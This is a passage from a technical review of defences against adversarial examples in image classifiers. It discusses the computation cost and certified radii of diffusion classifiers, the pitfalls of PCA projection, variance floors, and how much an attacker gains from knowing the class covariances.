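The computation required is another obstacle. Classifying one image took about 10 seconds, or 1.4 with a modified network, compared with 0.01 for an adversarially trained one. *ADBM* (2024) uses a diffusion model to clean images before they are classified by an ordinary classifier, and estimates that the robust diffusion classifier needs several hundred times as much computation to run. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) proposes using a different kind of image generator to reduce the computation needed for generative classification.

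The strongest evidence for diffusion classifiers comes from robustness certificates. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for the plain version, but the certified Euclidean radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156. The guarantee weakens as low noise levels get more weight, which is consistent with the calculation for Gaussians.

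They then combined the method with randomised smoothing, adding noise of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and comparing the classes only at higher noise levels. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 82.2% at a radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 38.2% at 1. Certifying the largest radius required more noise, which lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 77.3%.

These radii are small compared with the usual budget of 8/255 per coordinate, which allows a Euclidean change of about 1.7. The certificates also take a lot of computation. Each image requires 10,000 noisy copies, and the most accurate version compares 10 classes at up to 1,000 noise levels for every copy. That comes to about 100 million runs of the network per image, although the paper's figure is a billion.

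### Removing low-variance directions

Projection is a simpler defence that discards some input directions before classifying. It works well when the remaining directions are enough to separate the classes. In the earlier two-dimensional example, class 1 had a standard deviation of 0.01 along t and 1 along s, and class 2 was a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1. If the centres are 5 apart along s, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can make the optimal classifier mislabel nearly all of class 1, so its robust error is about 50%. A classifier that ignores t has a clean error of 0.6% and a robust error of 0.8%.

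If the classes share a centre, however, they differ only along t, so a classifier can only guess once t is removed. The variance floor does much better, with a robust error of about 10% at the best noise level. It discounts evidence that the attacker can easily change but keeps the rest.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method of projection, keeps the directions in which the data as a whole vary most, and these can include the direction that makes the classifier fragile. In the running example, the variance along that direction is 0.0001 for the compact class and 1 for the spread-out class, so the pooled variance is about 0.5. PCA would rank this direction far above one in which both classes have a variance of 0.01.

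PCA can also remove a safe and useful direction. In the two-feature example, if the narrow feature has means of ±0.2, the optimal classifier makes almost no errors, even under an attack of size 0.1. But that feature's pooled variance is only 0.04, compared with 2 for the wide feature. Keeping only the first principal component would raise the clean error to 16% and the robust error to 18%.

These two mistakes may help explain why PCA failed to make networks robust in the tests that Haldar and colleagues cite. Their own explanation is slow learning along thin directions, and they recommend second-order training. In their box model, discarding those directions would make the overlapping inputs impossible to classify. If 10% of each class lay in the overlap, the clean error would be at least 5%.

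*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* chooses directions partly by how far an attacker can move an input along them. If the attacker can change each of n coordinates by ε, the input can move by ε along a direction that uses one coordinate, and by ε√n along one spread evenly over all n. The method therefore limits the shift in the projected input to at most κε, where κ is between 1 and √n. For each colour channel of CIFAR-10, which has 1,024 coordinates, 200 directions captured over 99% of the signal with κ between 19 and 21, compared with a maximum of √1,024 = 32. The pixels were first converted to frequencies, so the limit applies to changes in frequency coefficients.

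For Euclidean attacks, the limit on κ has no effect, because an attacker can shift the input by the full ε along any remaining direction. The method then reduces to ordinary PCA.

According to the paper, a robust classifier should sometimes keep low-variance directions rather than remove them. In one example, two classes are shaped like parallel pancakes, thin in one direction and wide in all others. If the thin direction involves few coordinates and the class means are far enough apart along it, the robust classifier keeps that direction and discards the wide ones.

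### What an attacker gains from knowing the covariances

For Gaussian classes, the means, covariances and class frequencies fully determine the optimal boundary. An attacker who knows them can work out which class is easier to attack, in which directions it is weakest and roughly how large a change is needed. The attacker doesn't need access to the classifier, as long as its boundary is close to the optimal one. Richardson and Weiss mention a 2020 attack that uses only the principal components of the data and no model.

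Knowing the direction can matter far more than the size of the change. If a class is thin in only one of 3,072 directions, a random change typically has about 1/55 of its length along that direction, so it would have to be about 55 times as long as a well-aimed change to have the same effect.

An attacker who can compute a network's gradients gains less from the covariances, since the gradients already give a direction of attack. Covariances also don't reveal errors a particular network acquired in training, and the smallest variances of image classes are hard to estimate.

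Keeping the covariances secret is not a sound defence because anyone with similar data can try to estimate them. The error rates calculated above for the variance floor assume an attacker who knows both distributions and the classifier. With noise of 0.1, even that attacker must move an input at the centre of the compact class by 0.217 instead of 0.030.
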